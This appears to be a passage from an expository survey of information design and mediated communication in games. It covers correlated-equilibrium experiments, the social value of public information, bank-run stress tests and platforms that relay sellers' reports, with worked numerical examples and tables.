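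Recommendations alone cannot achieve this. Every number leads to investment, so replacing each one with the action it produces would leave only the message "invest" and restore the equilibrium in which both firms stay out. Bergemann and Morris note that the worst-case problem therefore has no simple characterisation in terms of recommendations.

Morris and colleagues replace obedience with *sequential obedience*, which requires that the provider can put the players in a random order, which may depend on the state, such that each player strictly prefers the high action even if only the players ahead of her take it. If in some state everyone prefers the high action whatever the others do, ordinary and sequential obedience together describe almost exactly what a provider can guarantee. In the example, the best guaranteed rule makes both firms act alike despite their different costs, whereas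 a provider that could choose the equilibrium would have firm 1 invest more often. Morris and colleagues show that acting alike is optimal more generally if the players are not too different and the provider does not itself prefer them to act differently. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) also find that with very many identical players, a much simpler set of private signals is enough, like those in "global games", where each player gets a slightly different reading of the state.

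### Whether people follow a neutral device

Laboratory experiments can test how players respond to obedient recommendations from a device with no stake in the outcome. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, used a version of Chicken in which each player gets 39 if both yield and 3 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 9 and the other gets 48. Their device recommended that both yield with probability 1/4 and that only one yield with probability 3/4. Each player would get about 31 on average if both obeyed, while no public signal could give them both more than 28.5.

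*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reports that participants followed about 80 percent of the recommendations. Cason and Sharma emphasized that players were reluctant to follow certain recommendations. With the payoffs that Duffy and Feltovich give for the game, a player told to yield expects 21 whether or not she obeys, so even slight doubt about the other player could lead her to disobey.

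Cason and Sharma then had participants play against computer programs that always followed recommendations, and the participants played the correlated equilibrium. They also did so when another person received the program's earnings, so generosity or spite probably does not explain why participants in the first version disobeyed. Cason and Sharma conclude that those participants did not trust one another to follow the recommendations.

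Duffy and Feltovich asked whether people would follow any obedient recommendation, including one that hurts them. They recruited 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, to play a game of Chicken. Each player got 7 if both yielded and 0 if both drove on. If only one drove on, that player got 9 and the other got 3. Everyone played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. Participants were told how the computer drew the recommendations and that following them was optional. Each participant saw only one of four kinds of recommendation.

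The "good" device drew each of the three outcomes other than a crash with equal probability. The "Nash" device chose one driver at random to drive on. The "bad" device recommended a crash 20 percent of the time and otherwise chose one driver to drive on. The "very good" device told both to yield 80 percent of the time. It would give the highest payoffs if everyone complied, but it was not obedient, because a player told to yield expects 6.6 from yielding and 8 from driving on.

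| Device | Obedient? | Payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Share expected if players ignored the device | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Nash | Yes | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | Yes | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | No | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

The column for players who ignore the device is based on the assumption that they play the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each drives on at random 40 percent of the time. They played roughly this way without recommendations, earning 5.39 on average.

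People mostly ignored the "very good" device, as the theory predicts, even though they would all have earned more by following it. By the last five rounds they obeyed it only 51 percent of the time, so they probably did not follow the "good" device just to please the experimenters. They also largely ignored the "bad" device, although its recommendations were obedient, meaning that each player would have done best to follow them if the others did. So a provider can expect players to choose its equilibrium only if they prefer it to what they would do without the provider. This is a milder problem than adversarial selection, in which the provider has to plan for the worst equilibrium.

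Even with the "good" device, both players in a pair followed the recommendations only 53 percent of the time. Average payoffs did not differ detectably across the four devices, but each device was tested in only four sessions of 12 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

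## When a public announcement changes play, and whom it helps

Duffy and Feltovich's devices gave each player a separate recommendation, but weather forecasters, central banks and bank regulators usually address everyone at once. If nobody has private information beforehand, a public announcement leaves all the players with the same posterior, and each knows that the others share it. They then play an equilibrium of the ordinary game whose payoffs are the expected payoffs at that posterior.

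### A test for unchanged play

In this invented example, two stallholders choose each morning between the town square and a covered hall. A stall earns 4 in the square on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, and 2 in the hall in any weather. Each earns 1 more if both choose the same place, because two stalls draw a bigger crowd. Let μ be the probability of a dry day. If both are in the hall, each earns 3, and one who moved alone to the square would expect 4μ, so both choosing the hall is an equilibrium when μ is at most 0.75. If both are in the square, each expects 4μ + 1, and one who moved alone to the hall would earn 2, so both choosing the square is an equilibrium when μ is at least 0.25. Dry and wet days are equally likely, so without a forecast either habit can last. Suppose their habit is the hall.

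A forecaster who is right 70 percent of the time moves μ to 0.7 or 0.3. Both choosing the hall is still an equilibrium after either forecast, so the habit can continue. If the forecaster is right 80 percent of the time, a forecast of "dry" moves μ to 0.8. A stallholder who moves to the square alone then expects 3.2 instead of 3, so the only equilibrium left is for both to set up in the square.

The same check works in any game where the players have no private information. It tests whether the plan they follow without news is an equilibrium at every posterior the disclosure rule can produce. If it is, play may stay the same. If the plan fails at some posterior, at least one player would gain by deviating from it there, so play must change whenever a signal leads to that posterior.

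| Forecast | Chance of a dry day after each forecast | Can both always stay in the hall? | Average earnings in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Yes | 3.0 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.3 or 0.7 | Yes | 3.4 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.2 or 0.8 | Not after "dry" | 3.6 |
| Always right | 0 or 1 | Not after "dry" | 4.0 |

Without the bonus for company, a stallholder would move to the square whenever μ was above 0.5, so the weaker forecast would be enough to move her. With the bonus, each needs stronger evidence before she will risk being there alone.

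A player's gain from abandoning the plan is an average over the states, weighted by their probabilities. With two states, the beliefs at which the plan is an equilibrium therefore form a single interval, here from 0 to 0.75, so only the lowest and highest posteriors need to be checked. If the plan is an equilibrium in each state when everyone knows the state, no announcement can force the players to give it up. If the prior is exactly at the edge of the interval, any informative announcement will sometimes push the posterior outside it.

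Passing the test does not guarantee that play stays the same. The stallholders may treat a 70 percent forecast of "dry" as a cue to move to the square together, where each expects 3.8. The cue need not concern the weather. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, refer to the economic literature on "sunspots", public events that do not affect anyone's payoff and change behaviour only because people expect others to respond to them.

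### A sender who must address everyone

If a sender can use only public signals and knows which equilibrium the players will choose at each posterior, he faces the same problem as the prosecutor did with one judge. Kamenica explains that the players' equilibrium actions at each posterior take the place of the receiver's best action. The sender's expected payoff is again a function of one shared belief, and the most he can get is the value of that function's concavification at the prior.

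Suppose the owner of the square collects a fee of 1 from each stall and designs the forecast himself. If the stallholders use the hall whenever that is an equilibrium, he collects nothing when the probability of a dry day is 0.75 or less and 2 when it is higher. His best forecast moves that probability either to 0 or to just above 0.75. The higher probability comes up almost two thirds of the time, so he collects about 1.33 a day on average. If the stallholders instead use the square whenever that is an equilibrium, they already use it at the prior of 0.5, so he collects 2 a day without publishing a forecast. The difference comes only from how the stallholders coordinate, since their payoffs are the same in both cases.

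With a single receiver, the sender never needs more signals than the receiver has actions. This limit can fail with several players because they may randomize in equilibrium, but Kamenica notes that one signal per state is still enough. Finding the best public signal can be hard when there are many states, and he cites a proof that it is computationally intractable in general, even when two receivers play a zero-sum game and the sender cares about a weighted sum of their payoffs.

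### An announcement that hurts everyone

A neutral provider can leave every player worse off by publishing the truth. The classic example comes from Hirshleifer (1971), *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Suppose two traders own harvests that depend on the weather. One will have 100 sacks of corn if the year is wet and none if it is dry, and the other will have the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and a trader's payoff is the square root of the number of sacks she ends up with.

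If the two traders agree in advance to share, each has 50 sacks whatever the weather, for a payoff of 7.07. If a forecaster who is always right announces the weather before they can make a deal, the trader who will have 100 sacks has no reason to share, and the other has nothing to offer. Their payoffs are then 10 and 0. Before the announcement, each expects a payoff of 5, the same as she would get from 25 sacks for certain, so each would give up as many as 25 of her 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer observes that a community of such people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the state before trading.

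Less accurate announcements do less damage. After an announcement that is right 80 percent of the time, the traders still insure each other, but on terms that reflect the new odds. The trader whose good year now looks likely gets 80 sacks in either kind of year, and the other gets 20.

| Accuracy of the announcement | Sacks for each trader after it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (uninformative) | 50 and 50 | 7.07 |
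| 70% | 70 and 30 | 6.92 |
| 80% | 80 and 20 | 6.71 |
| 90% | 90 and 10 | 6.32 |
| 100% | 100 and 0 | 5.00 |

A trader who assigns probability μ to her own good year expects a payoff of 10√μ after trading. This function is concave, so any spread of posteriors lowers its average. The judge decides alone, so her expected payoff is convex in her belief and free information can never hurt her. The traders lose because the announcement changes the terms on which they can trade.

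The announcement does no harm if the traders make their agreement before they hear the news, because each keeps her 50 sacks. Hirshleifer considers this order more realistic, since trading goes on continually. The harm can also disappear if people can act on the news. If knowing the weather let each trader grow an extra 12.5 sacks, the average payoff after a perfect announcement would be 7.07 again.

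In another of Hirshleifer's examples, a public announcement changes prices but not what anyone consumes. Everyone has the same preferences and the same endowment of corn, 100 units now and either 200 or 80 next year. If an outsider announces that next year will be good, the price of a claim to corn in a good year rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and a claim to corn in a bad year becomes worthless. Consumption stays the same because identical people have no reason to trade with each other. But a single person who learned the news early could profit at the others' expense by buying good-year claims at the old price. He would then have a stake in publicising the truth, because that would raise the price.

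Hirshleifer also describes an opposite effect, in which people who disagree may together spend more on producing news than it is worth, because each expects it to prove them right. In his example, a horse race costs $100 to run and brings $5 of benefit through better breeding, but owners who are each sure of their own horse will still pay for it.

### When information helps every player

The traders' interests conflict, since every sack one gains is lost by the other. The stallholders' interests don't conflict, because both do best when they are both in the square on a dry day and both in the hall on a wet day. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2002), in *Positive Value of Information in Games*, show that this lack of conflict is what matters. Suppose that, given what the players know, one achievable combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. Then some equilibrium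 reaches it, and no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more. With a perfect forecast, each stallholder can average 4, and no vaguer forecast lets either do better.

A single decision-maker always meets this condition because she has no one to disagree with, so Blackwell's comparison of tests is a special case. Bassan and colleagues also prove a converse. If the players disagree about which payoffs in an achievable set are best, there is a game with that set in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with coarser information to every equilibrium with finer information.

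The result guarantees a good equilibrium but does not rule out bad ones. If the stallholders' bonus for being together were 3 instead of 1, a perfect forecast would let them average 6 by meeting in the square on dry days and in the hall on wet ones. But the reverse would also be an equilibrium, because neither wants to be alone. Each would then average 4, less than the 5 they would get by staying in the hall without a forecast.

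In a zero-sum game, information that only one player receives cannot hurt her, because she could ignore it and still guarantee herself as much as before. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) characterises when one information structure is better than another for such a player in a repeated game. If a public announcement in a zero-sum game helps one player on average, it must hurt the other.

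Outside zero-sum games, a player may lose by being the only one to learn something. If one trader knows the weather and the other knows this, the uninformed trader will refuse to share, because only a trader who expects an empty barn would offer. The informed trader's expected payoff falls from 7.07 to 5. If her knowledge were secret, she could keep her 100 sacks in her good year and share in her bad one, for an average of 8.54. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the usual conclusion, that information can hurt the person who gets it, comes from comparing the equilibria of two different games. When he embeds both situations in one larger game, a player whose information alone improves cannot be worse off in equilibrium. This result does not cover public announcements, which change what everybody knows about everybody else.

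### Too much weight on the public signal

Morris and Shin asked what happens when people already have private information and a public source adds to it. Their model builds on Keynes's comparison of investors to newspaper readers who try to pick the face that other readers will pick as the prettiest. Each of a very large number of people chooses an action aᵢ, a number. The state θ is also a number, and person i's payoff is

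−(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

Here Lᵢ is the average squared distance between her action and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over the whole population. The constant r, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about matching others rather than matching the state. Her best response is

aᵢ = (1 − r) × (her estimate of θ) + r × (her estimate of the average action)

The matching part of the payoff averages to zero over the population, because one person's gain from being near the crowd is a loss to others. Morris and Shin therefore measure social welfare by the average of −(aᵢ − θ)², which depends only on how close the actions are to the state.

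Everyone sees a public signal y, and each person also sees a private signal xᵢ. Each signal equals θ plus an independent, normally distributed error. A signal's *precision* is one divided by the variance of its error, and it is α for the public signal and β for each private signal. Someone who wanted only to estimate θ would give the public signal a weight of α / (α + β).

To find the equilibrium, suppose everyone puts weight κ on her private signal and 1 − κ on the public one. Private errors cancel out across the population, so the average action is κθ + (1 − κ)y. Each person knows y and estimates θ as before. Substituting this into the best response gives her a weight on the private signal of (1 − r + rκ) × β / (α + β), which in equilibrium must equal κ. Solving for κ gives

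aᵢ = [αy + (1 − r)βxᵢ] / [α + (1 − r)β]

The private signal counts as if its precision were only (1 − r)β. To see why, suppose the two signals are equally precise, and a person sees a private signal of 10 and a public signal of 0. Her estimate of θ is 5. She expects other people's private signals to average 5, so she expects their estimates to average 2.5, and she expects them to think other people's estimates average 1.25. Each further step brings the figure closer to the public signal. If r is 3/4, she chooses 2.

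Averaged over the population, the expected squared distance between action and state is

[α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]²

It falls whenever private signals become more precise. A more precise public signal raises it exactly when r is above one half and

β/α > 1 / ((2r − 1)(1 − r))

The right-hand side has a minimum of 8, at r = 3/4. So a more precise public signal does harm only if private signals are more than eight times as precise as the public one. The table sets r at 3/4 and β at 1.

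| Precision of public signal | Weight that its precision warrants | Weight in equilibrium | Error of actions | Error of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The last column gives the average squared error in people's estimates of θ, which falls whenever public precision increases. A neutral provider who wants people to be well informed would therefore publish even a poor signal, but one who wants good decisions would withhold it. People in the model are rational and are not misled, but they rely on the public signal because they know others see it too, so its errors move everyone's actions together.

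Morris and Shin show that a more precise public signal always helps if people have no private information. If the provider can choose any precision up to some limit, the best choice is either to publish nothing or to publish at that limit. If society cares about the average action rather than each person's, people's reliance on the public signal does more harm, because private errors would otherwise cancel out. They also report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials felt that noise in the monthly ones was making markets too volatile.

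Miyashita and Ui (2024), in *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games*, point out a gap in Morris and Shin's proof that the model has only one equilibrium, which never shows that one term vanishes. Ui and Yoshizawa proved uniqueness in another way, so the formulas still hold.

### The replies

The result drew attention as an argument against openness at central banks. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepts the model but argues that it supports openness. Harm occurs only if the public signal's error variance is more than eight times that of a private person's signal, and for most values of r the factor is higher, such as 10.7 when r is 5/8 or 7/8. Central banks spend far more on studying the economy than any private person does, and Svensson cites Romer and Romer's finding that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

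Svensson also shows that publishing a signal is better than publishing nothing whenever α is above (2r − 1)β. Because this threshold is always less than β, a public signal that is as precise as a private one is always better than none. In the table, the threshold is a precision of 1/2.

In their published reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept these conclusions but note that the hurdle can be high when r is close to 1. If r is 0.95, for example, the public signal must be at least 90 percent as precise as a private one. They also question the assumption that all errors are independent, since a piece of conventional wisdom could mislead everyone, including the central bank. In their example, the bank has two sources, one affected by the common error and one free of it. It can publish its best estimate from both or only the estimate from the second.

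If the bank's first source is fully exposed to the common error, the bank's best estimate is more accurate than its untainted source alone, but publishing the best estimate gives actions a higher average squared error (0.39, against 0.35 for publishing only the untainted source). Svensson replies that the bank is more likely to be half as exposed, as it would be if it averaged many private reports. Publishing the best estimate then gives an error of 0.20, so it is better to use all the bank's sources. Which case is closer to the truth is an empirical question that remains open after this exchange.

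Central banks also learn from markets, and Morris, Shin and Tong worry that the more successfully a bank shapes market beliefs, the more it will see only its own views reflected in them. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank intervene in the economy as well as make announcements, and report that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's original conclusion.

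The answer also depends on whether matching others has any value for society. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) compares how strongly people want to coordinate with how strongly they would need to for the common good, in a general class of games with quadratic payoffs. In Morris and Shin's model, people put weight r on coordination although it has no social value, so they overuse the public signal. When people want to coordinate exactly as strongly as the common good requires, they use their signals as a welfare-maximizing planner would tell them to. More information then cannot hurt, since the planner could always tell them to ignore it. Svensson mentions models in which more public information raises welfare, by Angeletos and Pavan, with increasing returns to joint investment, and by Hellwig, with price-setting firms.

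Morris and Shin show that players who want to differ from one another, as competing producers do, give too much weight to their private signals rather than to public ones.

### The weight people give to public signals

Cornand and Heinemann measured these weights in the laboratory (*Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, 2014). When participants had an incentive to match one another, they gave a public signal more weight than an equally precise private one, but less than they would in equilibrium.

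People who reason only a step or two ahead would behave this way if a first-step player chooses her best estimate of the state and a second-step player responds to a crowd of first-step players. When the signals are equally precise and r is 3/4, the weight on the public signal is 0.5 for a first-step player, 0.69 for a second-step player and 0.8 in equilibrium.

The difference matters for Morris and Shin's result. In the worst case in the table, where the public signal has a precision of 1/8, equilibrium play raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.33. If everyone were a second-step player, they would put a weight of only 0.19 on the public signal and the error would be 0.94, so the signal would help slightly instead of doing harm.

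### Public information that replaces private learning

So far, people have received their private signals for free. If they have to buy them, a public report gives them a reason to buy less private information, which economists call *crowding out*. Ui's *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) gives a formula for how much people buy when each unit of precision costs the same. In Morris and Shin's game, one more unit of public precision makes each person buy 1/(1 − r) fewer units of private precision. If r is 3/4, that is four fewer units.

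The table applies the formula with r = 3/4 and a price of 1/16 per unit. The payoff loss is the error of actions times 1 − r, as in the payoff function, plus the money spent.

| Public precision | Private precision bought | Total precision | Error of actions | Spending | Average loss in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |

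The free report leaves people less well informed, and their actions move further from the state. They are still better off because they save more on information than they lose through their errors. A neutral provider who measured success by how much the public knows would need a precision of 4 before its report did any good.

This gain depends on how the cost of private information rises. Ui shows that crowding out is largest when every unit costs the same. If each unit costs more than the last, people cut back less on private information, so they save less and a more precise public signal can again reduce welfare. A policymaker who does not know the costs and wants the best worst-case outcome should publish everything in this game, because the worst case is a constant cost per unit. Ui offers this as a new argument for openness at central banks.

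*Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022), a companion paper, lets people choose any kind of private signal at a cost proportional to the uncertainty it removes. Public information reduces the total amount people know if and only if they want to match one another. With no such motive, they cut their private learning by exactly as much as they receive in public information. Publishing nothing is never best, because people who know very little spend too much on learning more. But over a middle range of precision, a more precise public signal can reduce welfare, and in Morris and Shin's game this happens at lower values of r than when private information is free.

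The provider can also make the announcement less public. According to Svensson, Cornand and Heinemann had earlier argued that more precise public information can improve welfare if the provider does not give it to everybody. Miyashita and Ui study a class of games with many similar players, in which the provider cares only about the averages, variances and correlations of the players' actions. They prove that an optimal disclosure rule in these games is to tell some players the exact state and the others nothing.

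### A full report or a pass mark in a bank run

A bank run involves both kinds of provider. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (Kuhle 2013) describes a standard game that fits this case. Each of very many depositors decides whether to run. Running costs 0.4, and a depositor who runs gets 1 if the bank fails, so she runs if she thinks the chance of failure is above 0.4. The bank fails if the share of depositors who run is larger than its strength, θ, so it fails even if nobody runs when θ is below 0, and survives even if everybody runs when θ is above 1.

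Suppose each depositor knows only her own estimate of the bank's strength, which has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The depositor who is indifferent between running and staying thinks the bank is below its breaking point with probability 0.4. Because errors are symmetric, 40 percent of depositors at a bank exactly at the breaking point have more favourable estimates than hers and stay. The other 60 percent run, so the breaking point is a strength of 0.6. Weaker banks fail and stronger ones survive.

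Now a neutral examiner publishes each bank's exact strength. By the test for unchanged play, calm depositors can stay calm at any bank with a strength between 0 and 1, but a run is also an equilibrium there because it would succeed. The report might save every bank between 0 and 0.6, but it might also bring down those between 0.6 and 1. A rough enough report avoids this uncertainty. In this example, Kuhle's condition for a single equilibrium implies that the error in a public estimate must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.28. A more precise estimate can give depositors enough shared information for either a run or calm to become self-fulfilling.

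An authority that wants to stop the run can announce only whether a bank's strength is at least 0.35.

| Report | Banks that fail if depositors stay calm when they can | Banks that fail if they run when they can |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.6 | Below 0.6 |
| Exact strength | Below 0 | Below 1 |
| Pass or fail at 0.35 | Below 0.35 | Below 0.35 |

When a bank passes, the most worried depositors learn that it is not as weak as they feared, so they are less inclined to run. Depositors with slightly better estimates then expect a smaller run and have less reason to join it, and the same reasoning applies in turn to those with still better estimates. With a pass mark of 0.35, there is therefore no equilibrium in which anyone runs on a bank that passes. A pass mark of 0.25 would be too low, because depositors could still run on some banks that pass. Everyone runs on a bank that fails.

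Goldstein and Huang study a policy of this kind in *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (2016), where a government commits to abandon a currency peg or other policy whenever its position is too weak. Inostroza and Pavan study bank stress tests, assuming that depositors will settle on the equilibrium the authority likes least. They find that the authority's best policy leads everyone to act alike, and they give conditions under which a pass-or-fail test achieves this.

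The authority's choice between the two reports depends on how it expects depositors to behave. If it trusted them to stay calm, it would prefer the exact figures, because a bank with a strength of 0.2 would then survive but would fail under the pass mark. It would prefer the pass mark if it feared the worst, but it would then have to refuse a pass to a bank at 0.2, even though a pass would save that bank if depositors believed it. If the authority made exceptions, it would soon pass every bank, depositors would go back to relying on their own estimates, and every bank below 0.6 would fail.

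## Mediators who rely on what the players tell them

A bank examiner can inspect the books before deciding whether a bank passes, but many intermediaries have to rely on the players' reports. An online marketplace seldom tests the goods on sale, and the mediator in a pay dispute knows only what the two sides tell her. She can still commit to a rule for passing information on, but the rule has to be based on the players' claims about the state rather than the state itself.

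### Honest reports and obedient actions

A mediator collects a private report from each player and then sends each player a private message. Everyone knows the rule that turns reports into messages, and the rule may involve chance. An outcome that players can reach in equilibrium with the help of some mediator is a *communication equilibrium*.

Myerson and Forges showed that it is enough to study rules under which the players report truthfully and the mediator recommends an action to each. If a player would have lied under some other rule, the mediator can build the lie into the rule, so the player has no need to tell it. The outcome is then a communication equilibrium if no player gains by misreporting (honesty), by departing from the recommendation (obedience), or by doing both. The last condition is needed because a lie might bring out information that is useful to someone who plans to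 disobey.

Bayesian persuasion requires only obedience, but a mediator who relies on what the prosecutor reports also needs him to be honest. Suppose the mediator asks the prosecutor whether the defendant is guilty and then advises the judge. The prosecutor gives whichever answer is more likely to bring a conviction, so he is honest only if both answers are equally likely to bring one. The advice is then unrelated to guilt, so the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3, which is too low to convict. The prosecutor therefore does no better with the mediator than with cheap talk.

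### Noise that makes honesty worthwhile

A mediator can help when the two sides have some interests in common. In Crawford and Sobel's model, for example, a lobbyist knows the best policy, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, but wants a policy 0.25 higher. He can't tell the politician anything useful directly, so she sets policy at her expectation, 0.5, and her average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

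Suppose a mediator asks him whether the best policy is below 1/6. If he answers yes, she recommends a policy of 1/4. If he answers no, she recommends 7/12 with probability 0.9 and 1/4 with probability 0.1.

The politician is willing to obey. A recommendation of 7/12 comes only when the best policy is between 1/6 and 1, and the average of that range is 7/12. A recommendation of 1/4 follows a "yes" two times out of three, when the best policy averages 1/12, and a "no" one time out of three, when it averages 7/12, so the weighted average is 1/4.

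The lobbyist is willing to answer honestly. If the best policy is exactly 1/6, he wants 5/12, which is equally far from 1/4 and 7/12. If the best policy is lower, he prefers 1/4, which he gets for certain by answering "yes". If it is higher, he prefers 7/12, which he usually gets by answering "no".

The noise is needed to keep the lobbyist honest. If the mediator only relayed his answers, the politician would respond to "yes" with a policy of 1/12, and a lobbyist who knew the best policy was just under 1/6 would say "no". Mixing in some of the high cases raises the policy after an honest "yes" to 1/4. The lobbyist cannot add this noise himself, because he never wants to send the low message when the best policy is high. With the mediator, the politician's average squared error falls to 0.0625.

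No mediator can do better for the politician here. Alonso and Rantakari (2022), in *The art of brevity*, show that in a class of models that includes this one, a change of rule helps the politician exactly when it helps the lobbyist in the most extreme state, which here is the one where the best policy is 0. Under the rule above, the lobbyist already gets the policy he wants in that state.

Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani worked out the best mediator for this model in 2009. If the lobbyist wants a policy that is higher by b than the politician does, and b is at most one half, the politician's lowest possible error with a mediator is b(1 − b)/3.

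| How much higher the lobbyist wants policy | Error with direct talk | Error with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The gain is largest when the conflict is moderate, because direct talk is already precise when the conflict is slight, and even a mediator learns nothing when it is severe. Alonso and Rantakari add that the shape of the conflict also matters. If the lobbyist wants one and a half times the best policy, the two sides agree when the best policy is 0, and the lobbyist can describe the best policy in very fine detail when it is near 0. They prove that one round of direct talk then serves the politician as well as any mediator, and that games like this exist for every average level of conflict.

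### A platform that takes the seller's word

The lobbyist's wishes depend on the state, whereas a seller usually wants to sell the product whatever it is like. Corrao and Dai (2026) study such senders in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*. Their example is a laptop that suits either designers or gamers, and the seller knows which. Suppose there are two designers and one gamer. The laptop is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and 0 to anyone else, and the price is 1/3. The seller wants as many buyers as possible. Everyone hears the same message.

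Each of the two designers buys if the probability that the laptop suits gamers is at most 2/3, and the gamer buys if it is at least 1/3. The seller therefore has two buyers when that probability is below 1/3, three when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and one when it is above 2/3. The prior probability is 0.2.

With cheap talk the seller can get only two buyers. Every message he uses must bring the same number of buyers, and at least one must leave the probability at 0.2 or lower, where only the designers buy. If he could commit to a verifiable test, he would choose one that leaves the probability at 0 with chance 0.4 and at 1/3 with chance 0.6, and he would average 2.6 buyers.

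A platform that cannot test the laptop but can commit to a rule falls in between. Out of 150 laptops, 30 suit gamers. When sellers report honestly, the seller's best rule sorts them like this:

| Platform's message | Suit gamers | Suit designers | Posterior | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "For designers" | 0 | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| "Could be either" | 20 | 40 | 1/3 | 3 |
| "For gamers" | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

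The three messages have probabilities of 8/15, 2/5 and 1/15 and bring 2, 3 and 1 buyers, for an average of 7/3. A seller who reports that the laptop suits gamers gets the second message with probability 2/3 and the third otherwise, for an average of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3 buyers. If he reports that it suits designers, he gets the first message with probability 2/3 and the second otherwise, for an average of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 7/3. Both reports bring the same average, so he has no reason to lie. The third message, "for gamers", brings only one buyer, and without that risk every seller would claim to have a gaming laptop.

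Corrao and Dai express the honesty requirement as zero covariance between the seller's payoff and the posterior. A report of "gamers" makes high posteriors more common, so if payoffs tended to be higher at high posteriors, every seller would make that report. In the example, the average of posterior times payoff is 2/5 × 1/3 × 3 + 1/15 × 1 × 1 = 7/15. The average posterior times the average payoff is also 1/5 × 7/3 = 7/15, so the covariance is zero. Cheap talk is stricter because it requires the same payoff at every posterior the seller uses.

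A mediator can match persuasion only where cheap talk already does. The proof starts with any honest rule under which some messages earn the seller more than others, and makes each message more or less frequent in proportion to how far its payoff is above or below average. Payoffs and posteriors have zero covariance under an honest rule, so the average posterior does not change. The new spread is therefore still Bayes plausible, and it earns the seller more. A sender with a verifiable test could have used it, so the original rule does worse than persuasion. Under the platform's rule, for example, the payoffs differ from the average by −1/3, +2/3 and −4/3. Multiplying each message's weight by one plus three quarters of its difference removes the message "for gamers" and leaves weights of 2/5 and 3/5 on posteriors of 0 and 1/3, which is the persuasion rule.

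Apart from some borderline priors, a mediator improves on cheap talk only if moving away from the prior in some direction first raises the seller's payoff above what cheap talk gives him and later drops it below. The laptop's prior of 0.2 has this property, since the number of buyers rises to three and then falls to one. A prior of 0.8 lacks it because cheap talk brings one buyer there and no posterior brings fewer, so the platform has no message that would penalize the seller. Corrao and Dai find that this changes if the platform can also control the price, because a price of zero can serve as the penalty.

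The theorem about matching persuasion assumes that the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state, and a counterexample shows that the theorem can fail without this assumption.

### Whose side the mediator is on

Corrao and Dai's mediator picks the rule that is best for the seller. It would make no difference to the lobbyist whose interests the mediator served. His average loss equals the politician's average squared error plus 0.0625 under any rule she obeys, so they rank all such rules the same way. An impartial mediator who wanted the politician to be well informed would therefore also choose the rule that is best for the lobbyist.

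The seller and his buyers prefer different disclosure rules. A platform that wanted buyers' beliefs to be as accurate as possible, by average squared error, would choose posteriors of 0, 2/3 and 1. It would give the vague message to 16 of the 30 gaming laptops and 8 of the 120 designers' laptops, and the message "for gamers" to the other 14 gaming laptops. The same rule also gives the buyers their largest total gain.

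| Source of information | Posteriors | Average number of buyers | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.2 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Platform on the seller's side | 0, 1/3 and 1 | 2.33 | 1.02 |
| Platform that wants accurate beliefs | 0, 2/3 and 1 | 2.07 | 1.11 |
| Seller with a verifiable test | 0 and 1/3 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| Perfect test | 0 and 1 | 1.8 | 1.20 |

Even the impartial platform cannot reveal everything, because a seller with a gaming laptop would then get two buyers by lying and only one by telling the truth. It blurs the information only as much as it must to keep the seller truthful. Under the same constraint, the seller's platform sends the message that brings three buyers as often as possible. Buyers still do better with the seller's platform than with a seller who can commit to a verifiable test, because the platform must sometimes send bad news. One cheap-talk equilibrium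 gives buyers slightly more, 1.03, and in it only one of the designers buys after the vaguer message. Corrao and Dai show that when the prior is below 1/6, the seller's platform is better for buyers than every cheap-talk equilibrium.

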